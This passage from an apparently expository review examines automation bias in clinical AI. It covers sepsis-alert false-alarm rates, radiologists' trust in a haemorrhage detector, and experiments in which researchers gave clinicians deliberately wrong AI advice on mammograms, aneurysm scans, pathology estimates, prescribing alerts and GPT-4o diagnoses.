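The measured rate of false alarms also depends on whether researchers count patient stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untuned second version silently on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset), 14.5% of positive results were right, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked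 whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, 4% of positive results were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method counts a score that stays high as a new false alert each time, so it exaggerates the burden in a hospital whose software alerts only once, but it is closer to what a nurse experiences when the warning returns throughout a shift.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours would have greatly reduced alerts, though most of the remaining alerts would still have been false. At Tufts, however, muting reduced the hourly area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts triggered the muting just before some patients became septic. A hospital that mutes alerts therefore needs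 to test the tool with muting on.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. These validations show what staff would have experienced, but they did not measure clinicians' trust.

### A haemorrhage detector in daily use

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national US network. They asked about a tool the network used to mark possible bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans, which had a similar share of false alerts.

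An earlier evaluation in the network, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), found that the detector had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%. Because only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed, 21% of its flags were correct (1,192 correct and 4,464 false).

Staff elsewhere may have a very different experience of a similar tool. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes another company's detector in an emergency department where 14.3% of patients had a bleed. About 70% of its flags were right. This detector was somewhat more accurate than the teleradiology network's, but if bleeds had been as rare as they were in that network, only about 28% of its flags would have been right.

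In the survey, 12 of the 65 radiologists (18.5%) agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable. About a third said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Radiologists took about a minute longer to read scans with false flags than other scans without a bleed. Some of that extra time may be due to the scans themselves, since calcium deposits and motion blur can cause false flags and may also slow radiologists down.

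Only 32% of the radiologists agreed that the detector correctly identifies most haemorrhages, although by the network's own count it identified three-quarters of them. False alarms may have lowered the radiologists' overall opinion of the tool, including its ability to find real haemorrhages. The survey can't confirm this, because those who did not agree include radiologists who answered "neutral", and some may have been thinking only of the subtle haemorrhages they would want help with.

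About half of the radiologists (50.8%) said they trusted the detector when it agreed with their own reading, and two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted. The others had good reason to be cautious. Only 21% of flags were right overall, and the share was probably lower still for flags on scans where a radiologist had looked and seen nothing. The sensible response to such a flag is to look again, which a radiologist can do without trusting it. The tool can therefore still be useful, even though advice can improve a diagnosis only when it differs from what the clinician already thinks.

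These answers are opinions and do not show what the radiologists did with the flags. Only four of the 65 said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the detector had labelled it negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that this may not be the true rate of reduced vigilance, because people may be reluctant to admit to it. The accuracy figures don't show whether vigilance fell either. In the 2024 evaluation, the detector missed 384 bleeds that radiologists found. The radiologists' reports were used as the correct answer, so any bleed that both missed was counted as a clear scan. An omission error would therefore have made the detector look more accurate.

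### Telling clinicians how accurate a tool is

A hospital could tell staff how accurate a tool is before they start using it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared five conditions, from no AI to an AI with detailed information about its performance. The 272 participants were US adults from an online panel, who used details such as age, education and job to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. A later paper, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), uses the results to recommend designs for clinical decision support, although the participants were not clinicians.

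Each participant made ten practice judgements, then 40 paid ones, and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 paid judgements.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, the 80% figure, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
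| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group with no AI, which the researchers had recruited separately rather than by random assignment. The gains were small. Anyone who followed the AI every time would have scored 80%, and the best group got only one more answer right than that, out of 40.

Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed its advice by about 31% compared with showing the prediction alone. The estimated increase was about the same for right and wrong advice, though it was not statistically significant for wrong advice. People did not get noticeably better at judging when to follow the AI.

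Information about the individual case helped participants reject wrong advice when it was a good guide to that case. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When the accuracy for similar people was low, participants who saw it had 45% lower odds of following the wrong advice than those who saw only the prediction. When it was misleadingly high, their odds were 88% higher. A misleadingly high confidence score nearly tripled the odds.

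When the AI was wrong but confident, people did worse when they saw its accuracy on similar cases than when they saw the prediction alone. This information misled them less than the confidence score did, but that difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the information as especially valuable in these cases, but the original results do not support this. A hospital that wants to display accuracy on similar cases should first check how often that accuracy is low when the tool is wrong.

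A study of physicians also found little effect from general information. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 420 US family and internal medicine physicians a fictional case involving a tool called MedAssist. They randomly varied the decision the physician faced, the length of the tool's description and whether the tool recommended treatment. The decision was either whether to prescribe an antidepressant or whether to refer a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The description was five or ten sentences long, and the longer version added where the developers had built the tool, what data they had used and the tool's area under the curve.

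The longer description had no significant effect on physicians' confidence in their decision, how effective they thought the tool was, or their stated trust. The experiment tested whether more background information, including an accuracy figure, is reassuring. It did not compare a tool described as accurate with one described as poor, so the result does not show that physicians ignore accuracy.

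The type of decision mattered slightly more. Physicians deciding on a prescription rated their trust that the tool would be consistent for all patients 0.21 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those deciding on a referral, and said they relied slightly more on their own examination. These results were exploratory, and the two cases differed in the patient's condition as well as the risk, so the risk of prescribing may not explain the differences. Kim and colleagues do not report how the tool's recommendation affected the answers.

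Physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, were more likely to say that MedAssist had improved their care and their confidence, but they did not trust it more. The researchers could not assign this experience at random, and people who like AI may seek it out. The answers date from 2023 and early 2024, when 19% of the participants had used AI in clinical practice, so the results may not describe physicians today.

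A more promising approach would be to tell staff what share of alerts they should expect to be correct among their own patients. Scaringi and colleagues recommend accuracy figures based on local prevalence. *Is a score enough?*, a comment on AI severity scores in radiology, proposes showing the share of flags that are false and the share of unflagged scans that contain the disease. In the teleradiology network, these would be 79% and 0.7%. A radiologist who knew both numbers in advance would expect about four in every five flags to be false, and might not conclude from them that the software was broken. This is still a hypothesis, and the approach depends on local validation of the tool.

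### How experience shapes trust

Good results in a validation study can affect trust only if clinicians hear about them or notice them in their work. What clinicians notice probably affects trust more than what they hear, though the evidence is indirect. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, everyone with an AI saw it succeed and fail at the same rate, and the groups' final trust ratings did not differ significantly, whatever the researchers had told them. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The withdrawn stroke detector and the haemorrhage survey also suggest that what clinicians notice matters more, but neither provides a comparison between staff who had seen many false alarms and similar staff who had seen few.

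Experience is also an unreliable guide to accuracy, because each clinician sees so few alerts. At Michigan, 13% of the second sepsis model's alerts were right. If each alert were independent of the others, about one clinician in four would see no correct alert among their first ten. At Oregon, where 26% of alerts were right, about one in 20 would see none. Two nurses on the same ward could therefore form opposite views of the same software by chance.

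Clinicians also notice false alerts more readily than missed cases. A false alert interrupts the person who receives it, and a second look at the scan or the patient often exposes the error within minutes. A missed case may come to light days later on another ward, or never. Clinicians who judge a tool by the errors they notice may therefore distrust its alerts but still assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

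## Testing what clinicians do when advice about an image is wrong

Researchers can rarely tell from daily work how often wrong advice changes a diagnosis, because a radiologist reading a new scan does not know whether the tool's advice is wrong. A wrong-advice experiment therefore uses old scans with known outcomes. Researchers show clinicians advice that is wrong for some of the scans and compare the clinicians' answers with those outcomes.

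### How to build a wrong-advice experiment

Suppose a breast unit wants to know whether a cancer detector's mistakes would mislead its radiologists. It collects mammograms from several years ago and uses biopsies and later screening to establish which women had cancer. Each radiologist reads all the mammograms unaided. Some weeks later, when most of the images have faded from memory, the radiologists read them again with the detector's advice. The unit can then calculate:

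*Harm from wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate on the same images without advice*

Subtracting the unaided error rate removes the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. There may be many of these, because images that a detector gets wrong are often hard for people too.

When radiologists read the same images with and without advice, the two readings are commonly two to six weeks apart, which makes readers less likely to remember their first answers. But people change their minds between readings for no particular reason, and practice may make them faster or more cautious. If everyone reads unaided first, these changes look like effects of the advice. It is better to give each radiologist advice on half of the images in the first session and on the other half in the second.

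Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong and whether the errors are false alarms or missed cancers. They can use a real tool's mistakes, which resemble the ones staff will meet, or invent mistakes, which gives them more control. A test set with false alarms but no missed cancers cannot reveal omission errors, where clinicians overlook a cancer because the tool did not flag it, even if these errors would be common in practice.

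What readers know about the tool affects how carefully they check its advice, so researchers usually conceal that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings about the downsides of relying on computer marks reduced false alarms. They reduced missed cancers only when cancers were common in the test set, and some over-reliance always remained.

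Finally, researchers need an accurate answer key to measure over-reliance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared the original labels for 27 images with an independent standard set by radiologists. Measured over-reliance was 11.4% with the original labels and 7.8% with the radiologists' standard, so errors in the original labels accounted for nearly a third of the apparent over-reliance.

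Researchers must also decide what counts as harm. Radiologists grade breast findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which guides the patient's follow-up care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, grouped the categories that lead to similar care and scored the trainees' management recommendations separately. Under this grouping, changing a rating from category 1 to category 2 does not count as an error because both are benign, but it would in a study that scored the exact category.

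### The reference experiment in mammography

Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment as the clearest estimate of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what appeared to be an AI system. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

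| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, chose a wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In a screening programme, such errors could bring healthy women back for tests they don't need.

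The difference between the two columns probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram and the right ones presumably helped them. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% with no advice, then right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40, and the 60-point difference in the table combines both effects. The comparison is also valid only if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

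The results by experience are also ambiguous. All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, but with incorrect ones the very experienced group scored 26 points higher than the inexperienced group. The very experienced group may have relied less on the system, or may simply have been better at reading difficult mammograms. Having participants also read the mammograms without the system would have helped to separate these explanations.

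Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even radiologists with long experience, but its percentages are not estimates of what would happen in a screening unit.

### When a detector misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared readings of the same mammograms with and without a commercial detector. Their team, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the images again with the detector, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for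 suspicion.

The researchers selected 60 mammograms, including 28 on which this detector had made real mistakes. It had missed the cancer in 14 of those and marked a healthy breast in the other 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 showed a cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the detector missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the detector. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the detector. On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the detector. A typical reader correctly cleared three of these women alone and five or six with the detector.

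An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why false alarms could help readers to recognise healthy breasts. The detector put three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when they read it alone, but only two did so with the detector. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance, even though the researchers counted every visible mark on a healthy breast as a false alarm.

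Both results could also reflect a general shift towards recalling fewer women, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All ten readers did the unaided session first, so practice or seeing the images a second time could have caused some of that shift.

Whether the detector misses a cancer or raises a false alarm still matters a great deal. When it misses a cancer, there is no mark to question, so a reader can catch the cancer only by searching the whole image as if the detector were not there. A missed cancer may also delay treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary tests. Chen's team therefore advises companies to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Lowering the detector's threshold would do this but would also add marks, and median reading time was already 34 seconds for mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

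The eye-tracking results are much less striking than the change in sensitivity. On the cancers that the detector missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the detector and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the detector and 0.56 without it.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers overlooked cancers because they searched less. That is possible, but one fewer fixation is a weak explanation for missing nearly half of the cancers that readers had found alone. The number of fixations does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. Some may have looked straight at it and judged it harmless because the detector had not marked it. AI does not always reduce attention. Hall (2025) describes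 an earlier eye-tracking study, with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, in which readers spent more time looking at the areas around lesions when they had a detector from another company.

### False alarms on brain scans

Experienced readers of breast images coped well with false alarms, but trainees may not. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 MRI scans. On ten of them, commercial software had marked a normal structure, such as a loop in an artery, as an aneurysm.

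The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. Before they started, the researchers showed them five correct examples of the software's work to build their trust. Each radiologist read some of the scans with the software and the rest without it, then read them the other way round at least four weeks later. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The table shows how the radiologists judged the ten false alarms. Each group had three radiologists, so each group made 30 judgements with the software and 30 without it.

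| Readers | Rated "certainly not present", without software | Rated "certainly not present", with software | MRI follow-up advised, without software | MRI follow-up advised, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The residents, who had at most a year of experience in neuroradiology, became much less sure that the marked arteries were normal and recommended more than twice as many follow-up scans. The changes in the other two groups were small enough to be due to chance, but with only three neuroradiologists, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in that group.

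Specificity, a simpler measure, would have shown little of this harm. Across all nine radiologists it was 79% with and without the software. Among the residents it fell from 81% to 66%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Specificity also doesn't change when a resident moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", because the diagnosis is still right, but the resident may now send the patient for an unnecessary scan. The software also helped the residents, who found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it.

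False alarms might lead to more follow-up in a real hospital than they did here. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences.

The study did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed that its makers had designed it to miss very few, and showed little concern about misses. If they are wrong, their confidence could lead them to make the same kind of omission errors that the breast readers made.

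### Right judgements overturned in pathology

A clinician's answer can be slightly or badly wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of DNA sequencing.

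The experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 67, they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, replacing a wrong answer with a right one 29 times and a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560) and notes that this is within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard and colleagues' review.

This 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with over-reliance, which is a share of only the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the estimates, and the experts had got all of those right on their own, over-reliance would have been 38 out of 140, or 27%. Some of the 38 reversals may also have been unrelated to the AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a lot.

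When answers were scored only by whether they put a sample on the correct side of the threshold, the experts lost more right answers than they gained by agreeing with the AI. But their estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. A laboratory that needs the percentage itself might therefore judge the tool differently from one that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold.

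For half of the images in each session, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They overturned 19 right answers with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such wide variation, this difference could be chance. There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

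### An attempt to reduce the effect with heatmaps

A *heatmap* colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output, which might help a radiologist spot a mistake. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. They worked without AI in the first session, with an AI's suggested category in the second, and with the category and a heatmap in the third. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

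For half of the altered suggestions, readers saw the AI's category before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they recorded their own answer first, then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). Answering first seems to have given little protection, although the two figures measure slightly different things. When the AI's category came first, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of readings and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two radiologists, and the difference amounts to seven readings.

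With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. The odds of being misled fell by about 60% based on the raw counts, and by an estimated 44% and 39% after statistical adjustment.

Even these results may overstate what heatmaps can do, because the heatmap session always came last, after the readers had seen every mammogram twice and used the AI once. How the researchers created the errors may matter more. They changed the AI's suggested category, but if the heatmap still reflected the original analysis, it could have contradicted the new suggestion and exposed the error. When an AI makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look well founded.

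Dratsch and colleagues' experiment supports this doubt, because its interface also displayed a heatmap and the radiologists still often accepted the wrong suggestions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

### Whether the label "AI" matters

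Clinicians also take bad advice from each other, so some of what these experiments measure may have little to do with automation. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case histories, with written advice that was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but about half of the participants believed it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. The researchers described both sources as performing as well as experts.

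Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower in quality on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI. But labelling the advice as AI made no statistically significant difference to either group's accuracy, and both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The radiologists' stated opinion of the AI was again a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

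According to the published counts, when the advice was wrong, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about 50% of cases and the other physicians in about 62%. These figures include errors they would have made without advice, which can't be separated out because no participants read the cases unaided.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. Of the radiologists, 28% were susceptible and another 28% were right both times. The researchers conclude that susceptibility varies widely between people, but two cases per person are too few to establish this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% would be right twice, which is close to the observed result. A hospital should not use a test this short to decide which staff need closer supervision.

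The experiment suggests that a general tendency to accept plausible advice explains much of automation bias in reading scans. Software could still be more dangerous than a colleague, because this tendency can cause harm much more often. Doctors usually ask colleagues about only a few difficult cases, after looking at them first, while software can give advice on every case before the doctor has formed an opinion.

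### Unrealistic error rates

The main objection to these experiments is that the advice is wrong far more often than it would be in practice. Researchers have little choice. If a detector missed two cancers in every 1,000 women screened, a reader would need to examine about 7,000 mammograms to encounter 14 missed cancers, which would take almost 49 hours at 25 seconds each.

A high error rate increases the total harm. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the detector missed 14 of 40 cancers, and the readers' sensitivity on those 14 fell by 32 percentage points, which amounts to about 11 extra missed cancers per 100. If the detector had missed only 10% of cancers and readers had behaved the same way, they would have missed about three extra per 100.

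However, detectors can miss a larger share of cancers than this. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a detector from the same company on old screening mammograms. At a threshold meant to match an average radiologist's specificity, it missed 118 of the 379 cancers that doctors diagnosed within two years (31%). Taib and colleagues' detector missed 35% of the cancers in their set. That rate is not obviously unrealistic, although the proportion of mammograms with a missed cancer was far higher in their set than in screening.

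Frequent errors probably make readers more careful. If so, the experiments underestimate the danger of each error made by a reliable tool. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people monitored highly reliable automated systems less well. In one study, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but they still caught fewer than people working without it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and near the end of a shift. But readers in the experiments may not have become much more careful, because they could not always tell that the advice was wrong.

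The high proportion of cancers in the test sets probably has the opposite effect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues compared the original screening results for 758 women, half of whom had cancer, with new readings of the same mammograms by three radiologists who did not know how many cancers to expect.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test set, without AI | 81% | 67% |
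| Test set, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the test set and became quicker to suspect it. The difference from the original screening may also be partly because the original readers were different people who had access to information about symptoms and past biopsies. With the AI, the radiologists seemed to move back towards their threshold for suspecting cancer in ordinary screening. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. Comparing the two test readings suggests that the AI made them worse at finding cancer, but even with it they found more cancers than the original readers did.

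Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, so those readers may also have been unusually suspicious. This would help explain why, even before they saw the detector's marks, they wrongly recalled most of the healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. In ordinary screening without the detector, they would probably have found fewer than 71% of the cancers it missed, so their sensitivity would have had less room to fall when they used it.

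Over-reliance still occurs when cancers are rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched mammograms that seldom contained a cancer. They missed many cancers when the computer marked the wrong place or nothing, and wrong marks also led to more false alarms. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe the same pattern in earlier research on computer marks.

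To estimate the harm from a detector's mistakes, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the detector misses a cancer or raises a false alarm, and how likely staff are to go along with a mistake. Local validation can measure the detector's error rates, but the staff's response is harder to establish. Frequent errors in an experiment may make staff look less likely to follow a mistake than they are, and frequent cancers may make them look more likely to. No study here measured the size of either bias.

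## Testing what clinicians do when written advice is wrong

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking written advice can take as long as solving the case. Suppose a language model suggests lymphoma for a man with six weeks of fever and a new heart murmur, and cites four findings, all correct. His doctor still has to ask what else could cause these findings and which of them lymphoma doesn't explain. People defer to software more as its output gets harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

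The reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of German general practice trainees, some described fluent, plausible answers as persuasive. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Clinicians also choose when to consult a language model, whereas a detector typically runs on every scan. An experiment that makes everyone read the advice may exaggerate its influence, but if reading is optional, the average effect includes people who never looked at it. In practice, doctors probably consult a model most often about cases they find hard, where they are also least likely to spot a mistake.

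### False and missing prescribing alerts

Prescribing alerts are a simpler kind of written advice because a prescriber can check one by looking up the drug. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients. Every list contained one dangerous order, such as a wrong dose or a drug that interacted badly with another.

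Each student had three cases with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with no alerts. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the software gave no warning about the dangerous order and warned against a safe medicine instead, so a student could make an omission error, a commission error or both. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always check the system's built-in drug reference.

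| Alerts | Missed the dangerous order (omission error) | Withheld the safe medicine (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (159 of 324) | 7% (24 of 324) |
| Correct | 8% (28 of 338) | 5% (18 of 338) |
| Incorrect | 78% (277 of 356) | 64% (229 of 356) |

With incorrect alerts, students made more omission errors than commission errors, but false alerts increased errors more than missing alerts did. Students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous orders anyway, so the software's failure to alert added 29 percentage points. They seldom withheld a safe medicine without a reason, so false alerts added 57 points. Taib and colleagues found the reverse in mammography, where experienced readers coped well with false marks but missed cancers that the detector had not marked. The students had much less experience, and the alerts interrupted them and required a decision.

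Misplaced trust in the software may not explain all of the 29 points. In the cases without alerts, the researchers told students that nothing was checking their orders and advised them to use the drug reference to find errors. These instructions may have led some students to search harder.

Lyell and colleagues expected harder tasks to increase automation bias, but neither of the two changes they tested made a significant difference. One was complexity: complex cases had eight medicines instead of three, and 17 pieces of clinical information instead of six. The other was interruption: in some of the simpler cases, students had to stop and calculate a dose while reading about a drug. With incorrect alerts, students missed 79% of the dangerous orders in simple cases, 79% in interrupted cases and 75% in complex ones. They followed 69% of the false alerts in simple cases, 60% in interrupted cases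 and 64% in complex ones.

Despite these results, a busy ward may be riskier than a quiet one. Students without alerts missed 48% of the dangerous orders in complex cases and 46% in simple ones, so the complex cases were barely harder. After an interruption, students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen, which made it easy to resume.

### Planted errors in a language model's diagnoses

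Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a similar test with diagnoses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult conventional references and the model's recommendation for each case.

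The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other 22 to receive them unaltered. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The score measures reasoning, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. For the top diagnosis alone, the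 group given erroneous recommendations scored 76.1% and the other group 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because three of the six cases had no planted error in either group. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the other three, where the physicians who received errors would have scored about 62%, 23 points below the other group before adjustment.

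The 23-point difference includes both any harm from wrong advice and the loss of whatever help right advice would have given. The trial, like Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, had no group without advice, so its results can't separate the two. If physicians working without ChatGPT would have scored 62% on the three flawed cases, the wrong advice did no harm, but if they would have scored 85%, it caused the whole difference.

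Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did compare access to a language model with conventional resources and found little gain, but they planted no errors. So neither trial can show how much worse a doctor does with a wrong answer than with no answer.

Qazi and colleagues' results show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from errors. The training may still have helped, but the study had no untrained group to compare against. Qazi's group has since run *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warning cues with 72 physicians. The trial's Lahore University of Management Sciences registration lists ChatGPT-5.1 as an example of the models covered.

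### Errors that physicians would have made anyway

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each conversation and generated possible diagnoses. Doctors saw these suggestions in 140 randomly selected consultations, but not in the other 120. The hidden suggestions provided the missing comparison, because the researchers could count how often a doctor reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

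In 51 consultations, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and doctors could see it; their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). In another 47, the main suggestion was wrong but hidden from doctors, and their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). After adjustment, showing the wrong suggestion increased matching errors by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The study was too small to distinguish a large effect from none.

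Judging by the 40% with hidden suggestions, about seven in ten of the errors in the 57% would probably have happened anyway. Without that comparison, a reader might have attributed all of them to over-reliance. Difficult cases may mislead doctors and software in the same way. The assistant also worked from the conversation, so a doctor who asked mainly about the wrong disease may have steered it towards that disease.

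At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The doctors could not use outside references in either condition, so the comparison also differs from ordinary practice, where a doctor without AI can look things up.

### Reasons and citations

These trials did not vary the model's argument for its answer, so they cannot show whether a persuasive argument makes wrong advice more harmful. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, where they gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI that diagnosed skin conditions, with different kinds of explanation. The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises the results.

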